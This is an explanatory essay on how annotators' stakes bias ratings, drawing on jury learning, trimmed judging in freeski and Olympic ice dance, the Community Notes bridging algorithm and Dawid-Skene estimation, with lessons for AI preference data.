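In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round of the research, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw some in three of the five major models. Content interests seem to have influenced the quality ratings, since each party rated answers slanted its own way more highly than the other party did. However, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. Training on such ratings might therefore make a model's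 answers more balanced even with partisan raters, provided that people reward balance in everyday use as they did in a survey about bias.

Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade their own models for political bias and that the public's perceptions should help set the default. (He discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.) But he told Harrison that an answer people perceive as neutral may be factually wrong. If one party is wrong about a fact, a balanced jury is likely to settle somewhere between the truth and the mistake.

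### A bias to remove or a claim to a seat

Jury learning came partly from the idea that people with a stake should have more say, whereas the examples of balance treat a stake as a source of error. Ten of the moderators said they had given priority to groups targeted in the sample comments. Gordon and colleagues also let the jury's composition depend on the item, so women might get six extra seats when a comment mentions the MeToo movement.

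Jurors from groups that face abuse are interested raters, because they gain if the platform removes abuse aimed at people like them. A real court would excuse a juror with a stake in the case. Recusing interested raters item by item would exclude many of the people whom this way of choosing a jury adds.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, which helps to explain the disagreement. Annotators can extend the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time to consider. For example, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Annotators can also provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision counts because of whom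 they represent, as in a legislature.

Coyne is more concerned with annotators' roles than with what they stand to gain, but each role implies a different view of annotators who have a stake in what they judge.

| Role of the annotators | An example from Coyne | What a stake does |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Pulls the ratings away from what the designer wants |
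| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Contaminates the evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | Belongs in the result, if it is as common among the raters as in the community |
| Authority | Should the model say who won a disputed election, or decline to answer? | May be what entitles a group to a seat |

On a factual question, such as the correct dosage, recusal and blinding make sense because a person's interest has no bearing on the answer. Even then, people with a stake may know more. Coyne points to the argument that only people in a particular position can anticipate some of the harms a decision would cause them. Recusing them would remove that knowledge from the discussion, like losing the cardiologist from the meeting on muraglitazar.

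On a question of authority, excluding everyone with a stake would leave the decision to people who don't have to live with it. They aren't neutral either, since it is easy to tolerate abuse aimed at somebody else. This is a good reason to give affected groups a seat on the jury, but it doesn't apply to everyone who stands to gain from the result. A woman who receives abuse online is affected by the moderation policy whether or not she rates comments, whereas a trader who has bet on the leaderboard created his own stake, and it would be odd to give him extra votes because of it.

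How to treat a stake also depends on the question. When accountants judge which of two spreadsheets is more accurate, they are providing evidence, so their worry about being replaced is a bias. If the question is whether an AI system should be allowed to sign off a company's accounts, that worry is a reason to hear from them, though their clients and the public would also have a claim to seats on the panel.

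A developer therefore has to decide what it is asking before choosing raters. Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality being judged. For example, one group of annotators might check facts while a representative panel considers political controversies. The weak point is sorting the questions, because people who disagree about politics often disagree about which questions are factual. Whoever sorts them also determines whose stakes count as bias.

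### The power to allot seats

Suppose one group would rate a comment 1.5, another would rate it 0.8, and the platform removes comments with an average rating of 1 or more. If the first group has three of the 12 seats and the second has the rest, the average is 0.98 and the comment stays. If the first group has four seats, the average is 1.03 and the platform removes the comment. The developer can decide the case by moving one seat, and can see each jury's predicted vote before choosing, whereas a lawyer selecting trial jurors can only guess how they would vote.

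Gordon and colleagues provide a tool that finds the smallest change in jury composition that would reverse a verdict. It can show that a decision depended on a single seat, but it can also help someone who has already decided on the verdict find a jury that agrees. Less deliberate choices can have a similar effect. Three of the moderators said they chose groups partly by whether they expected them to recognize toxic comments as toxic.

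Coyne classifies jury learning as an example of authority, but it doesn't fit his own conditions very well. He thinks annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. A developer that picks the groups, looks at the verdicts and reallocates the seats is treating annotators more like extensions of its own judgment. Coyne considers combining these two roles inconsistent, and he warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company appears to hand over responsibility for a decision it still controls. Gordon and colleagues mention a similar risk, that a platform might use the jury to avoid blame for its moderation.

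Gordon and colleagues argue that somebody's views always prevail, and that jury learning at least makes the choice explicit. Under majority vote, the moderators' communities would have had a jury that was 74% White without anyone having chosen that. Gordon and colleagues want organizations to publish the composition of their juries and let the public try out alternatives. They compare the resulting debate to a Batson challenge, a procedure in US courts for objecting when a lawyer removes a juror on impermissible grounds, such as race.

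This is a convincing argument for jury learning over an unexamined majority vote, provided that developers publish the jury's composition. Gordon and colleagues can only recommend publishing it, since the method doesn't require it. Readers of a published composition also can't see which others the developer tried and rejected, much as they can't tell from an Arena score how many private variants a company tested. The developer could address this by committing to a composition before seeing any verdicts, or by letting the affected groups negotiate it.

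The public also can't object to traits that aren't on the list. The toxicity dataset recorded traits such as gender, race, age, education and political affiliation, but Gordon and colleagues don't mention recording financial interests. A jury could be balanced on every published trait and still consist largely of people who own shares in the platform.

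## Trimming extreme scores: judges and their compatriots in sport

In international sport, everyone knows which country a judge comes from, whereas an annotator's shares in a company are easy to hide. A judge who scores a compatriot has a source interest, and blinding can't remove it because the judge has to watch the athlete. Sports federations often publish every judge's marks and have changed their scoring rules on known dates, so researchers can compare how judges scored compatriots before and after a change.

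Researchers don't know a performance's true worth, so they usually measure bias by comparing a judge's mark with those of the other judges on the same panel. A bias that the whole panel shares doesn't show up in this comparison.

### Why a discarded score still matters

Many sports use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. If the $n$ scores in ascending order are $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$, the result is

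$$\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=2}^{n-1} x_{(i)}.$$

*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) reproduces a score sheet on which six judges gave a run 93, 93, 90, 94, 90 and 92. Dropping the 94 and one of the 90s leaves an average of 92. The table shows what the judge who gave the 94 would gain by exaggerating if they thought the run was worth 91.

| The judge's score | Mean of all six | Trimmed mean |
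|---|---|---|
| 91 (honest) | 91.50 | 91.50 |
| 92 | 91.67 | 91.75 |
| 93 | 91.83 | 92.00 |
| 94 | 92.00 | 92.00 |
| 100 | 93.00 | 92.00 |

Trimming removes the 94, but the 94 still raises the result by half a point. If the judge had given 91, trimming would have removed one of the 93s. Because it removes the 94 instead, both 93s stay in the average.

Trimming therefore limits how much a biased judge can change the result. Raising a score from 94 to 100 adds one point to the ordinary mean but nothing to the trimmed one. Below that limit, though, trimming gives a biased judge slightly more influence, because each remaining score is one of four instead of one of six, so exaggerating by one or two points distorts the result more than it would without trimming.

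### Freeski before and after the change

In freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event, skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow and each judge gives the run a single score from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores. The International Ski Federation then moved to six judges (occasionally seven) and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. All judges on a panel must come from different countries, so a skier can have at most one compatriot among them.

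Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons. They used the scores before any trimming, so a smaller bias in the later period means that judges behaved differently. Any effect of trimming on the final scores would be in addition to that change.

Their main model is close to the rating equation, with a term for the quality of each run and another for how generous each judge was that season. It estimates a single compatriot bias for the years without trimming and how much that bias changed once trimming began.

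| Extra points for a compatriot | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Men, simple difference in averages | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Women, simple difference in averages | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Men, model estimate | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Women, model estimate | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Both, model estimate | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Before the change, judges also gave their compatriots the panel's highest score about 28% of the time, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge on a panel of five. Afterward the shares were 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women, compared with 16.7% for an unbiased judge. Only the women's share was still significantly above the unbiased rate.

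The estimated bias fell by two thirds after trimming, but this fall of 0.24 points is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.57 to a rise of about 0.09. Krumer and colleagues stress that the bias was significant before trimming and insignificant after it, which is weaker evidence than a significant change would be. When they split the data by sex, score and stage of the competition, the fall was significant at the 5% level only in the men's finals, where the bias dropped from 0.64 to 0.11. In the women's finals it fell from 0.48 to 0.47.

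Two other changes may also have reduced the measured gap. Adding a sixth judge can shrink it even if nobody behaves differently, because the new judge may happen to agree with the compatriot. Krumer and colleagues calculate that this could explain a reduction of at most 20%. An automatic alert for large differences between scores began around the 2019/20 season, shortly after trimming, and might have discouraged favoritism by itself.

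The judges were mostly different people, too. Of the 55 judges in the data, 29 judged in the earlier period and 38 in the later one, so only 12 judged in both. The model allows for differences in strictness between judges, but not for the newcomers being less inclined to favor their compatriots. Snowboard halfpipe has always used trimming, so it might be a useful comparison. If bias fell there at the same time, trimming probably wasn't the reason for the decline.

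### Why trimming might change behavior

A judge who cares only about helping a compatriot should still give the highest score, as the example with the 94 shows. Krumer and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation discourages this. Freeski score sheets show the discarded scores crossed out, so anyone can see which judges repeatedly give the highest or lowest score. If that visibility is what restrains judges, showing the discarded scores may reduce bias more than dropping them from the average does.

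Such pressure could lead judges to copy their colleagues and hold back an honest minority view for fear of being crossed out. If the colleagues share a bias, copying would spread it. There is little sign of copying in freeski, where the spread of scores for the same run stayed about the same or rose slightly after the change. But an annotator who reads a joke differently from four others may be right about how her own community would take it, and a developer that publicly marked her score as an outlier would discourage her from giving her honest view.

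### The ice dance final of 2026

Figure skating has trimmed extreme scores for about two decades, but this didn't prevent a dispute at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance with 225.82 points, 1.43 more than Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States, as NBC Olympics reported. In the free dance, the second of the two rounds, the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, gave the French couple 137.45 and the Americans 129.74, according to Pro Football Network.

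The International Skating Union (ISU) told the news agency AP that a range of scores is normal, that several mechanisms reduce the effect of such differences, and that it had "full confidence" in the marks. A large gap doesn't prove dishonesty. Another judge preferred the French couple by 4.3 points, and one judge who was reportedly neither French nor American preferred the Americans by 3.7.

Trimming had little to remove, however. Skating judges grade each element, such as a lift or a spin, in whole steps up to 5, and score three general qualities in quarter points. The union trims each set of nine marks separately. ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), the official sheet for the free dance, identifies judges only by seat, but the marks in the first seat add up to the totals reported for Dabouis. Only one of the 24 marks she gave the two couples, a 9.50 for the Americans' presentation,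 was more extreme than every other judge's. She gave the lowest grade on seven of the Americans' nine elements, but at least one colleague gave the same grade each time.

On the Americans' choreographic steps, for example, Dabouis and one other judge gave a 4 and the remaining seven gave a 5. Trimming removed one 4 and one 5, so one 4 still counted. If Dabouis had also given a 5, trimming would have removed the only 4 and the Americans would have scored 0.12 points more, and such differences add up over two dances.

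She scored the French couple about 2.7 points above the average of the other eight judges and the Americans about 5.2 points below it. A study that looked only at how judges score their compatriots would miss the larger difference.

### What the result would have been without the compatriots

AP reported that the Americans would have won without the French judge's marks. Recalculating the scores confirms this, using the ISU sheet for the rhythm dance (the first round) and the free dance sheet. But an American judge reportedly sat on the free dance panel, in the fifth seat, and preferred the Americans by 4.1 points. The rhythm dance panel reportedly had no American judge.

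| Marks that count | Rhythm dance | Free dance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges, trimmed (official result) | France by 0.46 | France by 0.97 | France by 1.43 |
| All nine judges, not trimmed | France by 0.3 | France by 0.7 | France by 1.0 |
| Without the French judge, trimmed | US by 0.4 | US by 0.1 | US by 0.5 |
| Without the French and American judges, trimmed | US by 0.4 | France by 0.7 | France by 0.3 |

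Removing only the French judge leaves an American judge on the panel but no French one, an overcorrection that recusal can cause. Removing both seems fairer, and the French couple then keep the gold medal. But neither recount shows who skated better. If one judge raises the grade for a step sequence by one, and that mark is not trimmed, the couple gains about 0.15 points, so four such changes could reverse either result.

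Trimming widened the French lead, partly because it discarded the harshest grades for the French couple's twizzles, a series of fast turns. In the free dance, Cizeron made a visible mistake on the twizzles, and one judge gave the element a 0 while the others gave between 2 and 4. A trimmed mean drops the harshest grade whether it reflects a real mistake or a judge's bias.

A technical panel, separate from the nine judges, also affected the rhythm dance scores. NBC Olympics explains that the panel lowered the difficulty level of one of the Americans' elements, which reduced the element's base value by 0.75 points, more than the French lead in that round.

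This dispute was unusual more for its consequences than for its bias. Akabas, who analyzed the 2026 Olympic scores for the sports business site Sportico, found that 30 of 36 judges in the short programs scored their compatriots more favorably. The average advantage was 1.93 points in the short programs and 3.34 in the long ones. These figures are based on marks before trimming, so the effect on the results was smaller. But the judges favored their compatriots even though they knew the union would trim their marks, so trimming alone probably doesn't explain the improvement in freeski. The difference may arise because a skating judge spreads a preference over many small marks, whereas a freeski judge gives one score that anyone can see crossed out.

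### Trimming or counting heads

Before 2002, skating used something close to a majority vote. If five of the nine judges ranked a skater first, that skater won, even if the other four ranked the skater last. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, explains that this protects well against a biased minority but may encourage manipulation by a majority. At the 2002 Olympics, a coalition of five judges allegedly agreed to put a Russian pair first.

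A majority vote in 2026 would have given the rhythm dance to the French and the free dance to the Americans, each by five judges to four. The size of Dabouis's preference would not have mattered. However, one of the five judges who favored the Americans in the free dance did so by only about 0.02 points, and that vote would have counted as much as a clear preference. Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that the three judges besides Dabouis who favored the French in the free dance did so by a slim margin, but their margins on the score sheet were 1.0, 3.2 and 4.3 points.

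The choice between the two rules doesn't arise when annotators pick the better of two answers. If a vote for A counts as 1, a vote for B counts as 0, and A wins by three votes to two, trimming removes one vote from each side and A still wins by two to one. Trimming can change the margin but never the winner. It can change the outcome only when ratings are finer and several people rate each item.

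### Hiding the judges instead of the athletes

After the 2002 scandal, the skating union stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark. This differed from blinding, because the judges could still see who was skating. The union hoped to protect judges from outside pressure and break up deals between them, since a judge who had promised a vote could secretly go back on it. Opponents, including the US figure skating association, argued that the secrecy would prevent outsiders from noticing bias.

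Zitzewitz could no longer compare a compatriot's marks with those of the other judges, so he compared the scores that the same skaters received with and without a compatriot on the panel. This comparison captures the whole benefit of having a compatriot judge, including any votes that judge obtains from the others. In the older data, where the marks were still public, skaters with a compatriot on the panel also got higher marks from the other judges, which may reflect vote trading. Studies that use the other judges' marks as a neutral baseline, such as the one on freeski, would subtract this part of the advantage instead of adding it.

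When the marks became anonymous, the compatriot effect rose by about 20%, though this could be due to chance. It rose slightly again when the union introduced a new scoring system that relied less on subjective marks and replaced the majority rule with a trimmed mean. So many rules changed at once that the effect of trimming is hard to isolate. Secrecy was meant to reduce favoritism, but there is no sign that it did. The union has since gone back to showing each judge's marks, which made the 2026 dispute possible.

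### Who picks the judges

An earlier study by Zitzewitz, from 2006, found that past bias could help or hurt a judge's chances of reappointment, depending on who chose the judges. In figure skating, the national federations chose them and tended to pick those who had favored their compatriots most. In ski jumping, a central body chose them and tended to pick those who had shown the least bias.

The way judges are chosen may also explain part of the difference between freeski and skating. The International Ski Federation's council appoints freeski judges on a committee's recommendation. In skating, at the time of the 2012 study, an event's organizer chose which countries would supply judges, and those countries' federations chose the judges. A trimmed mean can remove some of the bias in a judge's marks, but a federation that chooses its own judges can respond by sending one who spreads the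 same bias more evenly.

### Keeping records on raters

AI developers can do the equivalent by hiding the model's name from the rater but attaching a permanent identifier, which can be a pseudonym, to everything the rater submits. An auditor who knows the rater's declared stakes can then check whether the rater scores one company's answers higher than other people score the same answers.

The number of ratings needed to detect one rater's bias depends on how strong the bias is. If it is $d$ standard deviations of the usual disagreement about an item, the auditor needs roughly $(2/d)^2$ items in which the rater has a stake. Zitzewitz found a bias of 0.45 standard deviations in skating, which takes about 20 items to detect, in line with his own figure of 20 to 25. The average bias in men's freeski before trimming was about 0.16 standard deviations, which would take more than 150 items to detect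 in one person. The check is therefore practical for regular annotators but not for visitors who vote a few times on a public website.

Making the records fully public would bring back the problem that worried the skating union. A company that had bribed raters could look up their votes and pay only those who voted as agreed. It is safer to give the records to an auditor but not to the companies whose models are being compared. The developer could also let the auditor assign raters to future comparisons, because a company that can both read the records and choose the raters has the same opportunity the skating federations had.

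## Discounting a rater's viewpoint: the Community Notes algorithm

Volunteers in Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X (formerly Twitter), don't declare a party, so their leanings aren't known in advance the way a sports judge's nationality is. The program's algorithm estimates each volunteer's viewpoint from past ratings and subtracts the effect of that viewpoint from new ones.

### From counting heads to bridging

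Volunteers on X write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

The program started in 2021 as Birdwatch. At first, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Volunteers tended to approve of notes from their own side, so a large enough partisan majority could decide what appeared. On 28 February 2022 the company switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which Wojcik and colleagues introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022).

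The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness, which is the number X is trying to estimate. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint. If a note's viewpoint is +0.5, the predicted score is a quarter of a point higher for a rater at +0.5 than for a neutral rater, and a quarter of a point lower for a rater at −0.5.

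This is almost the same as the rating equation with a strictness term, except that the algorithm has to infer both the rater's bias ($f_u$) and how much the item bears on the interest ($f_n$) from the ratings.

The algorithm adjusts all the numbers until its predictions come close to the ratings people gave. Suppose Dana and Eli approve of notes 1 and 2 and reject notes 3 and 4, while Farid does the opposite. Leniency can't explain this because all three approve of the same number of notes, and helpfulness can't because every note has both a supporter and a critic. The predictions fit if Dana and Eli have positive viewpoints, Farid has a negative one, and each note has the same sign as the people who approve of it. Reversing every sign would fit equally well, so plus and minus don't stand for particular parties.

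A note passes the basic test if its helpfulness is above 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) put both the overall mean and the average leniency at about 0.17. For a note with a helpfulness of 0.40, the algorithm therefore predicts a rating of about 0.74 from an average rater with a neutral viewpoint.

### Who gets the credit for a rating

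Imagine a note whose raters are all at +1 or −1 and have average leniency. (Most real viewpoints lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but whole numbers make the arithmetic easier.) If everyone at +1 rates the note 1 and everyone at −1 rates it 0, the algorithm has two equations to satisfy:

$$0.34 + i_n + f_n = 1, \qquad 0.34 + i_n - f_n = 0.$$

The algorithm gives the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.16. It attributes the split in ratings to the note's viewpoint, so X doesn't show the note. If both groups rate the note 1, its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.66, well above the threshold for showing it.

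If only people at +1 rate the note, and they all like it, there is one equation and no unique solution. The note may be excellent, or it may just suit their viewpoint. A similar problem arises on Arena if one model always writes the longer answer. The algorithm settles the question with penalties on large numbers, which Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) set out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. It minimizes

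$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2).$$

The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. In this example, the model's best fit after penalties therefore attributes five times as much of the praise to the note's viewpoint as to its helpfulness, 0.55 against 0.11.

| Who rates the note | Share who find it helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
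|---|---|---|---|
| Half at +1, who rate it 1, and half at −1, who rate it 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 90% at +1, who rate it 1, and 10% at −1, who rate it 0 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Only people at +1, who rate it 1 | 100% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Half at +1 and half at −1, who all rate it 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.66 |

The second row shows the main advantage over a majority vote. The old rule would have shown this note, but under the new one the larger side gains nothing from its numbers. These figures assume many ratings. When a note has only a few, the penalties pull its helpfulness toward zero, so it usually needs more ratings before it can be shown.

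The penalties pull raters' viewpoints toward zero too. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, warn that a new rater therefore looks neutral, and praise counts most when it comes from raters who look neutral. If everyone who likes a note has a viewpoint of +0.1, the note gets a helpfulness of 0.63 and a viewpoint of 0.31 (third row), so it passes even if they all belong to the same camp.

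### What changed after the switch

Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from before and after February 2022. The estimated viewpoints of raters and notes became less divided into two camps, even among volunteers who took part in both periods. But negative interactions between volunteers rose from 32% to 39% of all interactions. The company told volunteers about the new rule, so some may have changed how they rated, though the number of volunteers was also growing.

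It is less clear that the notes improved. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the increase could be due to chance.

The agreement behind a note can also break down once X displays it. Chuai and colleagues found that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. After display, raters with a history similar to the note author's added support, while those who usually disagreed with the author rated the note negatively. Publication may attract raters who care about the result, and they can undo an agreement reached by less invested raters.

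### Biased and dishonest raters

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm on simulated ratings, where each note's true helpfulness was known. In a small test, 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

Real volunteers rate only a tiny fraction of the notes. When the simulation copied this pattern, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, both error rates rose to between 30% and 40% in the baseline case. When raters differed widely in leniency, the algorithm hid more than 80% of the helpful notes. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. The simulated raters were all honest, so the errors came from bias, noise and too few ratings.

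The researchers then added bad-faith raters who marked down helpful notes. When these raters made up about 12% of the total and always behaved this way, the algorithm hid every helpful note. A group that targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to hide all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint, a group as small as 5% could sometimes hide 90% of the notes it targeted.

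X does filter out bad-faith raters, by removing those whose verdicts match the algorithm's less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this worked well until bad-faith raters made up about 12% of raters. Beyond that point, they changed the algorithm's verdicts, so their own no longer differed noticeably from them.

The simulation decided publication by the two thresholds after this filter, which makes it a test of the core model. The live system has other safeguards, which Selvam and colleagues describe:

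- X looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often and can drop their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to gather more ratings.
- A note needs at least four helpful ratings from people with positive viewpoints and four from people with negative ones.
- X keeps some notes waiting for more ratings before it confirms their status.

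The third safeguard would probably stop the note that only raters at +0.1 had praised. Truong and colleagues' results don't account for any of the safeguards, so the 12% and 20% figures don't estimate the share of raters needed to disable the live site.

Selvam and colleagues asked how easily a coordinated group could create false agreement. They used real ratings up to January 2025 for recent notes that already had at least ten ratings. Fewer than ten added ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness over the threshold. The same was true of up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold, but of none that scored below −0.05. In rare cases, a rating of "not helpful" can raise a note's score.

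This study, too, covered only the core model, without the safeguards in the list or a new one that X introduced as a result of the research. Under the new safeguard, X also calculates a score from ratings it requested from volunteers, and blocks a note if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. The researchers also held the other ratings fixed, but a poor note that reached the public would attract critics.

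Four of the seven authors worked on Community Notes and a fifth had been an intern there, so they had an interest in showing that the system is safe. But they published a weakness in their own product, and outsiders can check the calculation because X releases its code and ratings.

### Giving better raters more weight

Once the algorithm has subtracted leniency and viewpoint, it gives every rater's remaining opinion the same weight. That seems wasteful, since some people check a note's sources and others click at random. Goyal and colleagues therefore add one number per rater, $\rho_u$, which multiplies the note's helpfulness:

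$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n.$$

A rater whose adjusted ratings rise and fall with the notes' estimated helpfulness gets a high $\rho_u$ and more influence. The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene, who estimated each worker's reliability from the workers' answers alone.

The algorithm's designers rejected a simpler method that gives more weight to people whose ratings the model predicts accurately. Loyal partisans are very predictable, so this method would favor the raters whose bias the algorithm is meant to discount. Ordinary consistency checks on annotators can have the same flaw.

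Goyal and colleagues tested their model on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. It reached the same accuracy as the core model with 26–40% fewer ratings. However, they measured accuracy by how close each model's early estimates came to its own later ones, so a model whose estimates quickly converged on a wrong answer would also score well. The new model also did better in a simulation with known answers, and the difference grew with the share of bad raters.

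They also added coordinated attacks to the real data, and the targeted notes' scores moved 8–39% less with the weighting than under the core model. Their comparison leaves out the live system's safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the weighting would add to the protection X already has. The method gives more weight to raters who agree with the others, after adjusting for viewpoint. It doesn't measure good judgment directly, so if most raters share a bias, the few who don't may lose influence.

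### A second line of division

The algorithm places all raters on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one line is enough by fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings from more than a million people. They interpret the main line as a left-right political divide, although notes about guns and Gaza fell on the opposite side from notes about climate and immigration. Bertani and colleagues caution that viewpoints inferred from ratings aren't direct measures of ideology.

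To test how many lines are needed to describe raters' viewpoints, Andreou and Sirivianos took a later, smaller release of the data, hid 2% of the ratings and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 0.377 without any viewpoint term, 0.309 with one line, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so adding a second line improved the predictions but adding a third made almost no difference.

The researchers interpret the second line as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They also estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict how the same people would rate notes on COVID and Ukraine. Adding a second number for each rater reduced the prediction error more than the first number did. This suggests a lasting difference between people, but the test couldn't confirm that the second line measures the same difference,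 and part of it may be regional or linguistic.

Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

Adding the second line to X's model would still leave these notes with low helpfulness scores. Suppose that half of each party trusts institutions and rates a note 1, while the other half doesn't and rates it 0. A one-line model gives the note a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.16. A two-line model captures the split over institutions but also gives a helpfulness of 0.16. In the real data, Andreou and Sirivianos also found that the notes' helpfulness was low with either model.

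The second line matters more when the two groups are unequal in size. If 80% of each party trusts institutions, the average rating is 0.8, and the one-line model gives a helpfulness of 0.46, which is enough to pass. A two-line model would still give 0.16. So when a division doesn't follow the fitted line, the larger group decides the outcome, much as it did under the old majority rule.

For the prediction tests, the researchers refitted only the base model, without X's separate models for topics and groups of users, its minimum numbers of helpful ratings or its filters for raters. But the publication rates reflect the whole system, because they come from X's own decisions.

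### What the method could do for AI ratings

None of these studies used the scoring to train or rank language models. A developer could try it by training a reward model on each answer's helpfulness score instead of its average rating. People would have to rate many of the same answers, because the algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from overlapping judgments. Much preference data has too little overlap for that. On Arena, for example, each visitor judges answers to a different prompt.

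Where the ratings do overlap, the method could work well against partisan interests. Annotators wouldn't have to declare anything, and the developer wouldn't have to assign seats to declared groups or assume that their biases are equal and opposite. A developer who assigns items to annotators also avoids a weakness of Community Notes, where volunteers can seek out the notes they want to promote or suppress.

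But the algorithm would not remove bias from interests that don't follow the fitted line. If a third of the annotators own shares in one AI company and each rates its answers 0.3 too high, the average rating rises by 0.1. If the shareholders are spread evenly across the political line, the algorithm would count that 0.1 as helpfulness. A second line might capture the shareholders' bias, but only if that bias explains enough of the disagreement to stand out. The main line in AI ratings might also not be political. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra lines can pick up differences over writing style, tone or humor, and with chatbot answers the strongest division might well be over length. The algorithm would then correct for differences in taste but not for the bias from annotators' interests.

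Frequent raters have the most influence on where the line falls. On Community Notes, the most active 1% of raters supply 23% of the ratings. Ratings could be even more concentrated at a developer that relies on a few full-time annotators.

The algorithm also doesn't account for why people disagree. Suppose doctors rate an answer about a drug dosage 1 because it is correct, while everyone else rates it 0 because it sounds alarming. If the two groups have disagreed this way before, the algorithm will treat medical knowledge as a viewpoint and give the answer a helpfulness of 0.16. Unlike recused experts, the doctors still take part, but their knowledge hardly affects the score.

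Community Notes publishes 27% of notes about scams, compared with 7% of notes about immigration, a more politically divisive topic. A language model trained on scores from this kind of algorithm might learn to give inoffensive answers even when a more divisive answer would be more accurate.

An interest that all the raters share doesn't divide them, so the algorithm can't discount it. If they all add 0.3 to answers that flatter them, the algorithm counts the whole 0.3 as helpfulness.

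## Estimating each annotator's bias during preference training

Community Notes estimates raters' viewpoints to score notes. A developer training a language model can similarly estimate each annotator's errors or biases along with the quality of the answers. The approach dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate annotators' error rates and the correct labels together.

### Error rates without an answer key

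Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, explain the method in a survey of ways to combine unreliable labels. Each annotator has a table of error rates, which gives the chance of each answer for each true label. For example, an annotator who checks comments for toxicity might flag 90% of the toxic ones and 20% of the harmless ones. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at these rates and then alternates between two steps:

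1. It treats the error rates as correct and calculates how probable each label is for every item.
2. It treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates every annotator's error rates, along with how common each label is.

It stops when the numbers settle. Let $p_k$ be the share of items whose true label is $k$, and let $e_i(a \mid k)$ be the chance that annotator $i$ answers $a$ when the true label is $k$. The first step then uses

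$$P(k \mid a_1, \dots, a_m) \propto p_k \prod_{i=1}^{m} e_i(a_i \mid k).$$

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If she flags a comment as toxic and they don't, and toxic and harmless comments are equally common, the odds that the comment is toxic are 9 × (2/3)², or 4 to 1, although a majority vote would label it harmless. The second step counts her answer as 0.8 of a correct answer and each of theirs as 0.2. Repeated rounds therefore give more influence to annotators who agree with other reliable annotators.

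Estimating each annotator's bias usually works better than majority voting. On three datasets labeled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, majority voting got 34.9%, 21.3% and 10.3% of the labels wrong, and Dawid and Skene's method got 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3% wrong.

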